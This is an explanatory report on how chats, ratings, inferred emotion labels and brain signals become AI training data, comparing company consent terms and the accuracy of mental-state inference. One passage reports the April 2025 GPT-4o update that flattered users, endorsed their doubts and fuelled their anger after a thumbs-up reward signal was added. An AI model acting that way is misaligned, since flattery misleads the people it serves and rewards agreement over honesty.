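# Consent and governance for collecting people's inner mental states as AI training data

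## What is an inner mental state, and how does it become training data?

AI models learn their behaviour from examples, and people supply many of those examples by writing about themselves. Users tell chatbots about their marriages, their fears and what they plan to say to their boss. Other software estimates moods from voices and faces, and some consumer headsets record the electrical activity of the brain. Companies that hold this material can use it to train their next models. Lawyers, ethicists and regulators disagree about what permission companies need to do this, and about which limits should apply regardless of what people have agreed to.

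In ordinary usage, a mental state is a thought, belief, memory, emotion, desire, intention or motive. *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data* (Chandler, 2025) uses this everyday sense and sets aside the philosophical dispute over what mental states are, because legislatures are already writing rules about them. *Mental data protection and the GDPR* (Ienca and Malgieri, 2022) names three kinds. Cognitive states involve thinking, perceiving and remembering, such as recalling where one parked. Affective states are feelings, such as dread. Conative states involve wanting and intending, such as an intention to resign that someone has told nobody about.

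Ienca and Malgieri define mental data as any data from which someone could, with enough sorting and processing, infer a person's mental states. The source does not matter, so a diary entry qualifies, and so can a voice recording, a sleep log or a list of purchases. It is hard to say what falls outside the definition, because with enough processing almost any record of behaviour gives some indication of a mood or a wish. But the definition allows comparison between kinds of data that laws often treat separately.

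Neural data, which are measurements of nervous system activity, only partly overlap with mental data. A chat about grief is mental data but involves no sensor. A brain recording is neural data, but a neurologist may use it only to check basic physiology and learn nothing about what the patient thinks or feels.

### Disclosed, inferred and measured

The same mental state can become data in different ways. A student who cannot concentrate may disclose this by typing it into a chatbot, or an app may infer it from her slow answers in a memory game. She may also wear a headband with electroencephalography (EEG) sensors, which pick up the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, and the device may turn the signal into a score for "focus". *Two Kinds of Mental Privacy* gives this consumer use as an example.

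Disclosure is often the most reliable route, but Chandler lists the ways it fails. People lie because they fear stigma or punishment, a drowsy driver may not notice that he is drowsy, and a sincere witness may report a false memory.

People infer mental states when they read a friend's face, and software does so on a larger scale from text, voice and behaviour. These inferences can also draw on what people have disclosed. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2026) separates what users communicate from what a system can recover from the conversation. Passing remarks about work or housing can together imply something the user never said.

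Brain scanners measure blood flow or electrical changes, not mental states. Chandler describes how researchers infer one from the other. They choose a state, such as anxiety, induce it in volunteers while recording their brains, and look for a pattern that accompanies it. They then reason backwards, concluding that someone else who shows the pattern is anxious. Measured data therefore also require an inference before they become information about a mind, but unlike the other kinds of data, they come from the nervous system.

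### How a model learns from what people write

A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, produces text by predicting one token after another, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these weights.

In the first stage, pre-training, the model predicts each next word in a huge amount of text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned", where "right", "around" and "back" are all plausible endings. Early predictions are close to random. The training program penalizes each prediction, usually by −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. If the model gave "right" a probability of 1%, the penalty is 4.6. If it gave 50%, the penalty is 0.7. The program then adjusts the weights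 slightly to lower the penalty and moves on to the next word.

Much of the text used in pretraining comes from the public web, where people write about experiences such as depression or divorce, so information about their mental states can enter a model before anyone talks to it.

A pre-trained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers fix this in post-training, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in two steps. The company first trains the model on good replies written by people or by earlier models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The prompts can come from conversations with users, and part of the score can come from users' ratings.

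Those ratings can change how a model behaves. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, and one of the changes was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and fuelled their anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. The company's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause this, and that the clicks had probably amplified it because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Even a single click records how a person felt about an answer, which makes it mental data under Ienca and Malgieri's definition.

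A classifier is a program that sorts text into categories instead of writing it. To build one for emotions, developers collect messages that people have labelled "sad", "angry" or "neutral", have the program predict the labels, and correct its weights after each mistake. Language models are trained the same way, except that they predict the next word instead of a label, so developers often start from a finished language model and replace only the part that outputs words. They can also skip this training and give a general language model written instructions for classifying the text. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes twenty-five classifiers of this sort for ChatGPT conversations. They check for signs of loneliness, compulsive use and dependence on the model for emotional support, and some check the chatbot's messages, for instance for pet names.

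### One message on its way through

No real person wrote the following message; it is an invented example.

"I stopped taking my antidepressants, I don't love my husband, I voted out of spite, and you feel safer to talk to than he does."

Suppose a woman is signed in to a chatbot under her own name, with her settings allowing the company to train on her chats. In one sentence, she writes that she has stopped her medication, feels nothing for her husband, voted out of spite and feels safer with the chatbot. She has disclosed a health fact, an emotion or the absence of one, a motive and a reaction to an AI. She has also told the company something about her husband, who has had no chance to object.

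The company's servers store the message with her account, the time and the rest of the conversation. How long they keep it depends on the company and the settings. Google, for example, keeps Gemini chatbot conversations for eighteen months by default, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

Classifiers may then label the conversation automatically. A safety classifier could flag the remark about antidepressants as a medical risk, and a classifier for emotional cues could label the last clause as a sign of dependence on the chatbot. She never wrote that, and she might well deny it. The label is still new data attached to her conversation, and it records a mental state inferred from the one she disclosed.

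Some chats also go to human reviewers. Google's reviewers judge whether an answer was poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. A reviewer might decide that the chatbot should have urged this woman to speak to her doctor, and might write a reply that does so. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers. It keeps the reviewed copies for up to three years, even if the user deletes her history.

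Before training, companies try to remove whatever identifies people. OpenAI has published a tool for this called Privacy Filter, and uses a version of it internally. The tool masks eight kinds of item: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. The invented message contains none of these, so a filter with only these categories would leave it unchanged. If the woman had written "I don't love Mark", the filter would have replaced only "Mark". OpenAI warns that Privacy Filter is not an anonymisation tool. Other filters may go further. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promises in *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* to "filter or obfuscate sensitive data" in chats, but how much this removes depends on what counts as sensitive.

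The message can now enter a training set in several forms. It can be plain text for next-word prediction, a prompt paired with the reviewer's improved reply, or a prompt that the model answers several times so that reward signals can rank the answers. With its labels, it can also help train the next classifier.

OpenAI's explainer states that models do not keep copies of their training data and that training only adjusts the weights. This describes the mechanism fairly, but a model can sometimes reproduce a training text from its weights alone. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested how often a private detail must appear in the training data before a model reproduces it. They further trained small models on data containing planted email addresses and phone numbers, then gave each model the text that had preceded a detail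 to see whether it would complete it. They tested one model, Gemma-2-2B, on the same fifty details at different frequencies. It reproduced none of the details it had seen once, 36% of those it had seen five times and 90% of those it had seen ten times. Another small model reproduced almost none even after ten repetitions.

On this evidence, a model is unlikely to reproduce word for word a sentence that one woman typed once. This finding calls for some caution because the experiment used contact details, not confessions, and models far smaller than commercial ones. Developers also remove duplicates before training, as OpenAI (2025) describes, which lowers the risk further. Someone who brings the same trouble to a chatbot every night repeats herself in different words, but Noor and colleagues tested only exact repeats.

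Training on a text can leave detectable signs in a model even when the text cannot be recovered. A model tends to assign higher probability to texts it was trained on than to similar texts it has never seen, because training adjusts it to predict them. Noor and colleagues used a statistical test based on this difference. For several models, it distinguished details used in training from unseen ones with a score above 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The same test was barely better than chance at predicting which details an attacker could extract. So someone who already had the woman's message might be able to tell that a model had trained on it, but someone without it would be unlikely to extract it.

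### The legal terms

European data-protection law, centred on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), supplies most of the terms for judging each of these steps. The GDPR covers personal data, meaning any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. The message is personal data while it sits in the woman's account. Without the account, whether it is still personal data depends on whether anyone could single her out. The sentence alone would hardly allow that, but the surrounding conversation might if it mentions her employer, her town and her husband's job.

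The controller is whoever decides why and how to use the data, and it carries the main legal responsibility. For users in Europe, Anthropic names its Irish subsidiary as controller. A processor handles data on the controller's instructions. If the woman had typed her message into a counselling app whose operator rents a model from an AI company, the operator would normally be the controller and the AI company its processor.

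Under the GDPR, every use of personal data needs one of six legal bases: consent, a contract with the person, a legal duty, the protection of someone's life, a public task, or legitimate interest. Legitimate interest lets a controller use data without asking if it needs the data for a lawful aim and the person's interests do not outweigh that aim. A company may rely on several bases for one product. Google relies on contract when Gemini answers a question, on legitimate interest when it uses the chat to improve its models, and on consent when it uses voice recordings for that purpose. EU law requires an additional justification for some listed kinds of data, such as health data, and it is disputed how much of the invented message falls under that rule.

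Under the GDPR, a person consents only if she agrees freely, for a specific purpose, knowing what she agrees to and by a clear act, and she may withdraw her consent later. An opt-in system fits this definition because the company waits until she says yes. Under an opt-out system, the company goes ahead unless she says no, so it usually has to rely on a legal basis other than consent. OpenAI uses both systems. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on individuals' chats unless they opt out, but trains on business customers' data only if they opt in. The individual opt-out applies to new conversations, so someone who opts out has no assurance about earlier ones.

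## What inner states are being collected now, and on what terms?

AI companies collect most inner states through ordinary chats. Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 American users of ChatGPT and found that nearly half had discussed their health with it and more than a third had discussed their personal finances. Of those surveyed, 82% rated such chats "sensitive" or "highly sensitive", which put chats above email and social media posts. In the United States, which has no general federal privacy law, the companies' own terms largely determine what happens to these chats.

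### What six companies' terms allowed in 2025

King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, compared the terms of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They collected 28 documents, most of them as they stood in May 2025, by following links from each company's main privacy policy and opening an account with each chatbot to find the notices shown to users. They coded the documents by hand against a list of practices drawn mainly from the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), and checked each other's coding. The method records what companies tell their users, so it cannot detect a company that does something else, and it is hard to interpret cases where the documents don't mention a practice.

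King and colleagues concluded that all six companies appear to train on chats by default. Their evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose written policies do not mention AI training. They relied on a notice inside Amazon's Nova chatbot and marked the company "not specified" in their own comparison. Google and Meta wrote only that they could use chats for training.

Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic let users opt out of having their data used for training, while Meta offered no clear way to do so. Google's case is less certain. King and colleagues list an opt-out for Google in their comparison but write elsewhere that they found no clear route. OpenAI exempted business customers, as was typical of the group, so a manager who types her worries about a colleague into her employer's account gets more protection than if she typed them into a personal one.

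The companies also kept chats for very different periods. Anthropic deleted them after thirty days if the user refused training and kept them for up to five years otherwise. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI kept at least some chats with no end date. Meta said it would keep data for as long as it needed it to provide its products, comply with the law or protect its interests.

Company policies are least clear about children's chats. Anthropic barred users under eighteen but did not check ages at sign-up. Microsoft accepted minors and excluded their chats from training if they had signed in. Google trained on the chats of users aged thirteen to eighteen only if they opted in. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI did not say how they handle minors' chats, and King and colleagues inferred that all three probably train on teenagers' chats. That inference rests on the companies' silence, but it is reasonable because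 they otherwise train on chats by default.

Only Microsoft described removing specific kinds of personal information from chats before training, such as names, phone numbers and "sensitive personal data". OpenAI and Anthropic have since described their own filters. King and colleagues doubt that filters solve the problem, because chats include context. A record might show that someone has HIV, while a conversation may also reveal that they caught it by injecting drugs.

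### What has changed since

The largest change came at Anthropic, which until September 2025 trained on consumer chats only if the user had explicitly agreed. Anthropic announced in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) that it would ask Free, Pro and Max users to allow training, and would keep participants' chats for five years. Anthropic describes this as opting in, while King and colleagues describe it as a switch to training by default.

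The Verge reported at the time that when Anthropic asked existing users to let it train on their chats, they saw a pop-up with a prominent "Accept" button and, in smaller print, a training switch already set to "on". Anyone who pressed the button without reading further agreed to the training. These users had more say than people whose chats a company uses without asking, but Anthropic could not tell those who wanted to help from those who only wanted to dismiss the pop-up.

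Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* (2026) states that the company may use conversations flagged for safety review to train the models that enforce its rules, whatever the user has chosen with the training switch. Messages about hurting oneself or another person could plausibly trigger such a review, so the switch may not cover some of the most intimate chats. Anthropic does not use incognito chats to improve Claude, nor does it use files in connected services such as Google Drive unless the user copies them into the conversation.

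OpenAI still lets users opt out of training, and parents can control this setting for a teenager whose account is linked to theirs. The company does not train on Temporary Chats but may keep them for up to thirty days for safety purposes. If a user saves one, the account's usual settings apply to it.

OpenAI removes deleted chats within thirty days, but its *US privacy policy* (2026) makes an exception for chats it has already de-identified and separated from the account to improve its models. A user who deletes a confession from her history may therefore be too late to remove it from the training data.

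Google and Meta also collect chats. ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026) lists Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude as services that train on conversations and let users limit this in their settings. *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) includes Meta AI among the tools that collect conversations to improve their responses. According to King and colleagues, Meta also trains on posts, photos and captions from its other services, but not on private messages.

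All these terms assume that the company holding the chats stays in business. In October 2026 Character.ai, whose users talk to invented companions, filed for bankruptcy protection in the United States. Phillips, in *The Ticker Tape*, warns that the company's large store of intimate conversations, some with very young users, may now be sold or licensed. She does not report a sale, but such a store is an asset in a bankruptcy and could pass to a company that the users did not choose to confide in.

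### Who reads the conversations

People also read some of these chats. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) uses leaked documents and real prompts to show that OpenAI has hired hundreds of contractors to read users' conversations, sometimes in full, and to rate and criticise ChatGPT's replies. Part of their work is to make ChatGPT flatter people less and stop it presenting itself as human. The programme is meant to make the chatbot safer for vulnerable people, but it depends on strangers reading what those people write.

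The contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal details first, but the company acknowledged to Cox that sensitive details can get through. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, adds that reviewers can see a summary of ChatGPT's memories of the user above the prompt, which sometimes shows what the person has used the chatbot for and roughly where they may live. Removing the name therefore protects the user less, since a reviewer sees one conversation together with hints about others.

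Cox's outlet, 404 Media, asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. OpenAI did not answer before publication and later pointed to a help page. King and colleagues had already found such notices at OpenAI and Google in 2025, along with advice not to type anything the user would not want others to see. OpenAI's current help page lists four reasons for staff or contractors to read chats: investigating abuse, giving support, handling legal matters and improving models. Opting out of training removes only the last reason.

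Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review. According to Constantin, it does so for users who have the training setting on, after removing account identifiers. Contract workers for Meta told Business Insider in 2025 that they routinely saw information identifying users, and the reporters identified at least one person from the chats they received. These accounts are stronger evidence about the limits of such safeguards than any company's description of its filters.

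### How companies label feelings

Software also sorts chats by what they reveal, in far greater numbers than human reviewers could. For the 2025 study of emotional use of ChatGPT, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran classifiers over more than three million conversations and surveyed more than 4,000 users. They also ran a controlled trial in which nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT for 28 days. A small group of users produced a disproportionate share of the emotional cues, and very heavy use was associated with more self-reported dependence. The researchers designed the analysis so they would not have to read the conversations.

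Anthropic took a similar approach in *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025). It used Clio, a tool that automatically summarises and groups chats, to search about 4.5 million conversations for those in which people sought emotional support or personal advice, and found 131,484 (2.9%). It also estimated from their words how thousands of people felt at the beginning and end of these conversations, and found that the mood they expressed was slightly more positive at the end.

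In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that in a given week 0.07% of active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Of the 800 million weekly users the company reported at the time, 0.15% is about 1.2 million people.

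Rare states are hard to detect reliably. Suppose 1,500 people in a million are planning suicide, and a classifier catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 1,350 people correctly and about 1,000 wrongly. These error rates are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any rare state. The classifier could give a rough total for a whole population, but more than two in five of the people it flagged would not be planning suicide.

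Companies apply the same methods to opinions. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from a single week and found that 5.75% of American chats touched on politics, public policy or social issues. About 0.01% of American chats asked whom or what to vote for. That is at most about 25 conversations, so the method can pick out very unusual ones. Together, these analyses show that both companies can sort chats by feeling or political subject.

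It is less clear whether the labels are then used in training. The studies of emotional use report totals, and nothing in them indicates that anyone trained a model on the labelled chats. The October 2025 work is closer to training, because OpenAI wrote definitions of distress with clinicians, then used them to measure ChatGPT's responses and retrain it. The clearest case is Anthropic's exception for chats flagged for safety review, which allows the company to train on a labelled conversation that the user had kept out of training.

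OpenAI promises in its US privacy policy that it does not process sensitive data to infer characteristics about people, which seems to limit this kind of analysis. Yet OpenAI also alerts parents with linked accounts when it detects a serious safety concern about their teenager. If the concern is self-harm, OpenAI has made a judgment about the teenager's state of mind. The promise and the alerts may still be consistent, because US state laws define sensitive data by list. The CCPA list that King and colleagues used includes health and religious beliefs but not emotions.

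### Reactions as a training signal

Developers value people's reactions to answers because those reactions show what people want. The reward signals described earlier commonly come from a reward model, a second model that learns from such reactions to score answers. If it gives two answers scores of a and b, it predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability 1/(1 + e^(b − a)). Scores of 2 and 0, for example, give a prediction of 88%. Each time a reviewer chooses between two answers, training adjusts the scores slightly to fit that choice.

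A user's correction can work in the same way. If she writes "No, I wanted comfort, not a plan" and the chatbot tries again, a developer can treat the second reply as the better of the two and so use her correction as a rating, though she never filled one in.

Clicking thumbs up or thumbs down on ChatGPT or Claude can send the company the whole conversation. OpenAI may train on that conversation even if the user has opted out. For example, if a woman who has opted out talks to ChatGPT about her divorce for an hour and then clicks thumbs up, OpenAI may train on everything she said. This condition appears in the company's help-centre page of August 2026 but not in the March version on its main website. Anthropic detaches the rated conversation from the user's identity, keeps it for up to five years and may train on it.

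Tone of voice could also provide a reward signal if software scored how pleased or irritated a speaker sounds. King and colleagues found that Google and Microsoft may train on voice data, but this finding does not show that either company scores tone.

Researchers have also used facial expressions and brain signals to train AI. Jaques, McCleary and colleagues, in *Learning via Social Awareness* (2018), recorded people's facial expressions as they looked at sketches drawn by a model. They then trained the model to produce sketches predicted to draw more positive expressions. New viewers rated the resulting sketches more highly and showed more positive expressions. In 2020, Duo Xu and colleagues at Georgia Tech used EEG to detect people's brain response to seeing a mistake. A program learning simple navigation games learned faster when it received this response as feedback.

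Both experiments were small, and their setups were very different from commercial chatbots. They matter for consent because much of a facial expression or brain response is involuntary, unlike a button click. Someone could agree to share her reactions in general and still be unable to choose which ones to share.

### Signals from the nervous system

Consumer devices now take such measurements outside the laboratory. Davis Wright Tremaine's *All the World's Neural Data, No Common Rule* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm, describes three. NextSense sells wireless earbuds with EEG sensors that play sounds to deepen sleep. InteraXon's Muse headband adjusts its audio during meditation in response to the wearer's brainwaves. Meta's Neural Band reads muscle signals at the wrist, so a user can write a message by moving a finger on any surface. The band detects the intention to move before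 the movement is visible. That intention is a conative state in the terms set out earlier, although a very modest one.

The terms for these devices are often weaker than those for chatbots. In 2024 the Neurorights Foundation, which campaigns for legal protection of brain data, surveyed thirty consumer neurotechnology companies. Twenty-nine appeared to allow access to users' neural data without meaningful limits, and 60% of the thirty told customers nothing specific about that data. The survey does not show how many train AI models on it. Davis Wright Tremaine also found no major provider that explicitly forbids using its devices' output in hiring or insurance decisions.

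Some companies record brain activity specifically to build AI. Conduit, a startup working on "thought-to-text" models, reported in December 2025 that it had collected about 10,000 hours of recordings from thousands of people in roughly six months. Participants wore headsets in small booths and talked or typed to a chatbot, usually for two hours. The models are trained to predict the meaning of what someone is about to say or type. Conduit has recorded far fewer people than the more than 900 million who use ChatGPT, but its participants knew they would be recorded, while few people expect that when they open a chatbot.

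The terms below are those of 2026 unless the table gives another date.

| Source | Route | Default | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal account | Disclosed | Training | Opt out for new chats, or use Temporary Chat |
| ChatGPT, business account | Disclosed | No training | None needed |
| Claude, personal account | Disclosed | Depends on a setting, which The Verge reported as preset to "on" for existing users in 2025 | Turn the setting off, or use Incognito |
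| Gemini, personal account | Disclosed | Training | Change the settings, or use Temporary Chat |
| Meta AI | Disclosed | Training | No clear route in May 2025 |
| Thumbs up or down on ChatGPT or Claude | Disclosed | The whole chat may go into training | Do not rate answers |
| Claude chats flagged for safety review | Disclosed, then inferred | May train safety models | The training setting does not prevent it |
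| Labels for emotion or distress | Inferred | Automatic analysis | No separate control among those in OpenAI's US policy |
| Consumer EEG devices and wristbands | Measured | In 2024, 29 of 30 firms set no meaningful limits on access | Varies by company |
| Recording sessions for thought-to-text models | Measured | Recording only of people who sign up | Do not take part |

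## How much of a person's inner life can such data reveal?

Arguments for special rules on brain data usually start with what the data can reveal. In *Mental privacy*, Szoszkiewicz and Yuste call neural data "uniquely sensitive" because they reveal thoughts, memories and emotions, including some that the person does not consciously recognise. Experiments support this only in part. Implants can pick up words that a person thinks without saying, but consumer sensors reveal far less about people than their chat logs do. Predictions from chat logs range from accurate to barely better than chance, and their errors affect some groups more than others.

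### Inference from writing

A language model can infer facts that a writer never stated, because learning to predict the next word teaches it which subjects, phrases and places tend to occur together. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who complains online about getting stuck at a junction waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, placed the writer in Melbourne because drivers there make hook turns. The researchers gave it the comment and asked, without training it for the task.

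Staab and colleagues tested how well language models infer personal attributes from text, using 520 public Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments. They spent about 112 hours reading the profiles and noting what they could about eight attributes, such as age, income and relationship status. GPT-4's first guess matched their labels 85% of the time, and one of its top three guesses matched 95% of the time. They estimated that a model does this work at a hundredth of the cost of human readers. Because the labels came from people reading the same profiles, the test covers only attributes that a careful reader could find. The eight attributes are also facts about a person's circumstances, not mental states.

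Later studies used people's real chats and checked the guesses against what those people reported about themselves. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) analysed the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. About a third of the 1.24 million messages collected contained personal information, and 11.6% of those concerned the user's mental state, personality or mood, three times the share that concerned physical health.

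Zaman and Garimella removed every message in which a user openly stated an age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, and asked an open model, Llama 3.3, to infer users' demographics from the rest. The model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both wrong guesses and missed cases, was 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. They also tried to predict how each of 212 Indian participants had voted. The score was 0.52 from chats, 0.46 from Google searches and 0.29 from YouTube viewing, so chats were the best of the three sources for predicting political preference, though not a good one.

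Wang and colleagues tested attributes closer to a person's inner life. They took 240 real profiles from an American health survey and had a Claude model, instructed to treat personal information as private by default, play each person in a conversation with a support chatbot. A separate model then tried to recover 21 attributes from each transcript. It could recover between 33% and 41% of a profile, and its first guess was right 76.5% of the time. In 239 of the 240 conversations, it found at least one sensitive mental-health attribute. Long conversations exposed no more than short ones, and very distressed characters exposed no more than calmer ones.

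No real person was confiding anything in that experiment. A model given the profile may place clues more neatly than a person would, although Wang and colleagues compared their transcripts with real counselling sessions and found a similar amount of disclosure overall.

### Depression and personality

Two 2026 studies tried to estimate depression from real chats and reached very different results. In *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026) collected 187,093 ordinary ChatGPT conversations from 766 people who had also filled in the PHQ-8, a standard questionnaire on depressive symptoms. On average, the 195 people with moderate or worse symptoms said words such as "I" and "me" more often, used more absolute terms, and chatted more often late at night.

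These differences between groups were of little use in judging any one person. The best prediction from word categories had an AUC of 0.59, which means that if one person is picked at random from each group, the program ranks the more depressed one higher 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Only 34% of the people it flagged were above the threshold, compared with about 25% if people had been flagged at random. Sehgal and colleagues concluded that such predictions are too weak for screening.

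In *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue*, Tieleman, Bell and colleagues (2026) adapted an open language model with 27 billion weights to output a depression score instead of words, and reached an AUC of 0.88. They all work for Slingshot AI, which makes the mental-health chatbot Ash and has a commercial interest in such monitoring. They trained the model on the first week of chats from 3,111 Ash users who had filled in the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. On 422 other users, its estimates were off by about four points on average. It correctly identified 92% of those with moderate or worse depression and 64% of those without it.

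Much of the gap probably comes from what people talk about. Ash users come to discuss their mood and sleep, while ChatGPT users mostly ask about other things. Tieleman and colleagues also used a far more capable method than counting word types. But the high score depends partly on who uses Ash, since more than four in five of the users they studied were above the threshold. If the model kept the same error rates among people like Sehgal and colleagues' participants, a quarter of whom were above the threshold, it would flag about 235 of every 1,000 people correctly and 268 wrongly. More than half of the people it flagged would be below the threshold.

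Personality is harder to infer than depression. In *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) gathered 62,090 chats from 668 ChatGPT users and trained small classifiers to sort each person into one of three levels of traits such as extraversion. The classifiers beat chance in several cases. For extraversion, chats about relationships and personal reflection improved accuracy by 44% relative to the baseline, so a baseline of one in three would rise to 48%. According to Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, the highest accuracy in this study was 61%, and predictions improved with longer histories.

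*Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (2025) tested language models on 555 interviews about recent emotional and social experiences. The models' personality estimates had a correlation of at most 0.27 with people's own questionnaire scores, so they accounted for at most about 7% of the variation in those scores. The models gave nearly the same answers every time, which could easily persuade a customer that the estimates were accurate.

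A chatbot's design affects how much it can find out about its users. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024) told a GPT-4 chatbot to draw out information relevant to personality, and its estimates had an average correlation of 0.44 with the users' scores. The average was 0.22 when the chatbot conversed more naturally. A company can therefore learn somewhat more about its users by changing the questions its chatbot asks, and the users may not notice.

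### Faces, voices and other people's labels

Software that reads emotions from faces relies on the idea that an expression shows a feeling. In a large 2019 review of the evidence, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues rejected the simple version of this idea. People scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but angry people often do not scowl, and people also scowl for other reasons, such as concentration. Expressions also vary with culture and situation.

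The problem is worse when the state being inferred is rare, as with a classifier of suicidal planning. In a hypothetical example, people scowl in 30% of their angry moments and 10% of their other moments. If one caller in twenty is angry, only about 14% of scowling callers are angry. Voices are ambiguous too, because people speak louder and faster both when delighted and when furious.

Developers often cannot check what someone felt, so they ask other people to label the face, recording or message. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) tests this practice on posts whose writers had reported their own emotions. Human readers and language models labelled the posts, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". Their agreement with the writers' reports ranged from 0 to 0.45, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The language models did better than the human readers on most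 emotions.

A classifier trained on outsiders' labels learns how a message looks to a reader, which may differ a good deal from what the writer felt. This applies equally to the labels that OpenAI and Anthropic attach to chats and to the face-reading systems whose use the EU restricts.

### Brain signals

The strongest evidence that a machine can detect unspoken words comes from brain implants. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) studied four people who had little or no intelligible speech because of a stroke or ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling muscles. Each had tiny electrodes implanted in the motor cortex, the brain region that controls movement. The researchers found that imagining a word produces a weaker version of the pattern of brain activity that appears when the person tries to say it.

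Three of the participants then imagined speaking whole sentences that the researchers had shown them, while a decoder turned the signals into text in real time. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words in the sentence. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the rates were 14%, 24% and 33%. Two participants also tried a vocabulary of 125,000 words, with rates between 26% and 54%. Training the decoder took up to an hour of each person's imagined speech, on top of earlier recordings of attempted speech.

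Kunz and colleagues also tested whether a decoder could pick up private thoughts that participants were not trying to communicate. They gave some participants tasks that people tend to do by silently using words. One woman memorised a sequence of three arrows and then moved a joystick to match. The researchers could tell from signals in her speech area which arrows she was holding in mind, probably because she was silently repeating their directions. Two others counted coloured shapes on a screen, and the decoder produced numbers that rose as they counted. When participants were asked to think freely, for example about a favourite film quotation, the output was mostly gibberish.

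They also tested two ways to stop the decoder from revealing private speech. For people who use an implant by attempting to speak, they trained the decoder to treat imagined speech as silence. This worked on recorded data, but they have not yet tried it in live use. For people who prefer to imagine speaking, they set up a mental password, so the decoder produced text only after the user had silently said a keyword. In a test with one participant, the system correctly identified whether she had said it 98.75% of the time.

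The password protects against unwanted output, but the device has to keep processing brain signals to detect it. If a company stored those signals to train a better decoder, the password would not stop someone from decoding them later.

Meta has the best result so far in decoding text from the brain without surgery. *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (Lévy, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) first showed the method. In that study, 35 healthy volunteers typed sentences they had just memorised while EEG or magnetoencephalography (MEG) recorded their brain activity. MEG uses a helmet-like scanner to pick up the tiny magnetic fields that brain activity produces. *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings* (2026) describes the second version, for which nine people each typed for ten hours in the scanner. The average word error rate was 39%. For the best participant, the system got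 78% of words right, according to The Next Web's *Meta's AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required* (2026).

This system decodes typing, an action the person has already chosen to perform. Implants still do much better at the same task, with error rates below 2%, according to The Decoder. Decoding words that people only read or hear is harder. In *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, which covers 723 participants, the correct word was among the model's top ten choices from 250 words at most 37% of the time, compared with 4% by chance.

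These results all depend on conditions that protect most people for now. Implants require surgery, and Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People's Privacy?* reported in November 2025 that only about 90 people had received one to control assistive technology over two decades. MEG requires a large scanner. The best decoders learn from hours of recordings of the same person, and the volunteers cooperated by imagining or typing what the researchers asked.

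Some of these conditions may weaken. Researchers are training models on recordings from many people, hoping the models will work on someone new. Conduit, the startup that recorded thousands of volunteers, is building models from pooled data. Meta's system kept improving with more data and performed almost as well with half the sensors.

Consumer devices reveal far less. According to Scientific American, their EEG sensors can indicate broad states such as alertness, focus, tiredness and anxiety. Szoszkiewicz and Yuste claim that scalp sensors can also reveal inner language, emotions and sexual orientation. But their strongest example of decoding language from EEG needed 175 hours of recordings to identify almost half of 512 phrases, and few people who buy a meditation headband will provide that much clean data.

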